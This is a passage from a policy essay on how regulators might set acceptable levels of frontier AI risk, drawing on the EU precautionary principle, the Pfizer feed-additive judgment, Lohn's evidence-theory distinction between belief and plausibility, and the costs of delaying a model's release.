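Other industries don't agree on a limit either. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable annual probabilities ranging from one in a million for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Whether a risk meets a limit also depends on how risks are grouped. American rocket launches used to have separate limits for debris, toxic release and blast, each set at 30 in a million. The regulator replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to their sum of 90. A developer could do the opposite by splitting one large risk into ten scenarios and showing that each is below the limit.

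*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists risk acceptance among the field's unsolved problems and finds no stable scientific consensus behind current practice. The Code of Practice leaves developers to set their own risk tiers, so for now the companies decide how much risk to the public is acceptable.

### When EU law allows action before proof

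EU law has dealt with uncertain dangers for decades without requiring an exact probability. Under the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), authorities may act before the science is settled only when a potentially dangerous effect has been identified and scientists have evaluated it as completely as possible but still cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. The treaty mentioned the principle only for the environment, but the European Commission also applied it to human, animal and plant health. The principle therefore fits an AI-assisted epidemic more easily than a campaign of political manipulation.

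The European Commission limits the measures that the precautionary principle can justify. A measure must be proportionate to the level of protection the EU has chosen, treat similar cases alike and be consistent with earlier measures. Officials must examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, review the measure as the science develops, and be able to say who has to produce the missing evidence. Sometimes the right response is to fund research or do nothing. The Commission also calls choosing an acceptable level of risk an "eminently political responsibility", which scientists can't take over.

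Two years later, a court tested these ideas when Pfizer challenged an EU ban on one of its antibiotics as an additive in animal feed. The EU had banned it because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass the resistance on to people. Pfizer argued, among other things, that the EU had assessed the risk wrongly and misapplied the precautionary principle. The Court of First Instance rejected all its claims in September 2002, according to a case summary by the UN Environment Programme.

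*Precautionary principle*, an article in the German Law Journal, explains that the court did not require the authorities to have conclusive evidence that the risk was real or that the harm would be serious. But they could not base a ban on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". They first had to carry out a risk assessment to judge how probable the harm was and how serious it would be. The judgment therefore requires some view of probability, though not necessarily a number.

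### What counts as more than conjecture

For AI, the Pfizer standard requires evidence about the steps that lead to a harm. Cyber offence would probably meet it, because models have completed simulated network attacks, agents have broken into real systems, and a state-backed group appears to have used a commercial model for espionage. The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. Models do well on written tests, but the laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices. An official could still cite both results, because the standard doesn't require all studies to agree. A scenario in which companion chatbots disrupt international commerce, with no evidence of how they would do so, would fail no matter how many raters found it reasonable.

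*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses evidence theory to make this distinction more exact. This branch of mathematics separates the evidence for a claim from the lack of evidence against it. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. In this technical sense, a claim is plausible to the extent that no evidence counts against it, which is a much weaker condition than having evidence for it.

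In Lohn's terms, an invented harm with no evidence for or against it has a belief of zero and a plausibility of one. Under the Pfizer judgment, it would count as conjecture. Officials who want to rely on precaution should therefore look for something closer to Lohn's belief, and not settle for the fact that nobody can rule a scenario out.

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers can show why people disagree. One group may put the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent, even though both see equally little evidence that it will happen. The second group may know, or think it knows, many more reasons why it won't. In that case, research on those reasons would be more useful than another alarming scenario.

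The two questions are useful even without the calculations that follow, which are less dependable. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15 and 20 per cent confident of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85 and 80 per cent represent ignorance, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32 per cent. If they represent confidence that no catastrophe will happen, it is about 3 or 4 per cent, depending on the formula. An official would therefore need to know what the experts meant before combining their estimates, and Lohn warns that the methods can still give strange results.

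### The cost of caution

Critics of the precautionary principle say that people who apply it consider the risks of acting but overlook the risks of holding back. Suppose that keeping a model off the market for a year avoids a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people, which saves 100 lives on average. If doctors could have used the model to save 300 patients that year, the delay does more harm than good. If the chance of disaster is instead one in 1,000, the delay saves 1,000 lives on average and does more good than harm.

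Restrictions can also create the kind of danger they are meant to prevent. If a regulator blocks a model that is good at finding software flaws, it may keep the model from criminals, but it also keeps it from the people who repair hospital networks. Letting vetted defenders use the model reduces this problem if the vetting works.

The Commission's version of the principle partly answers these critics, because it requires officials to compare the costs of acting and not acting and says that a total ban may be disproportionate. Gasiola and colleagues find similar balancing in the AI Act, which prohibits systems that infer employees' emotions at work but allows them for medical or safety reasons. A rule that nobody may release a model until they have proved it safe would be much harder to defend, because no test can prove that a model is safe.

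But when there are serious risks on both sides, precaution no longer settles the question. In the example of the delayed model, the answer depends on whether the chance of disaster is above or below three in 10,000. The Pfizer standard can establish that the danger deserves attention, but weighing 300 patients against an uncertain disaster requires at least a rough estimate of the disaster's probability.

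Officials can limit the harm from mistakes by choosing measures they can undo. Under the communication, a precautionary measure lasts while the scientific evidence is incomplete and the risk still seems too high. New evidence on antibiotics took years, but AISI's findings on Claude Mythos Preview changed within weeks. A restriction based on one model's test results therefore needs a review after a few months, and somebody has to be running the next round of tests before then.
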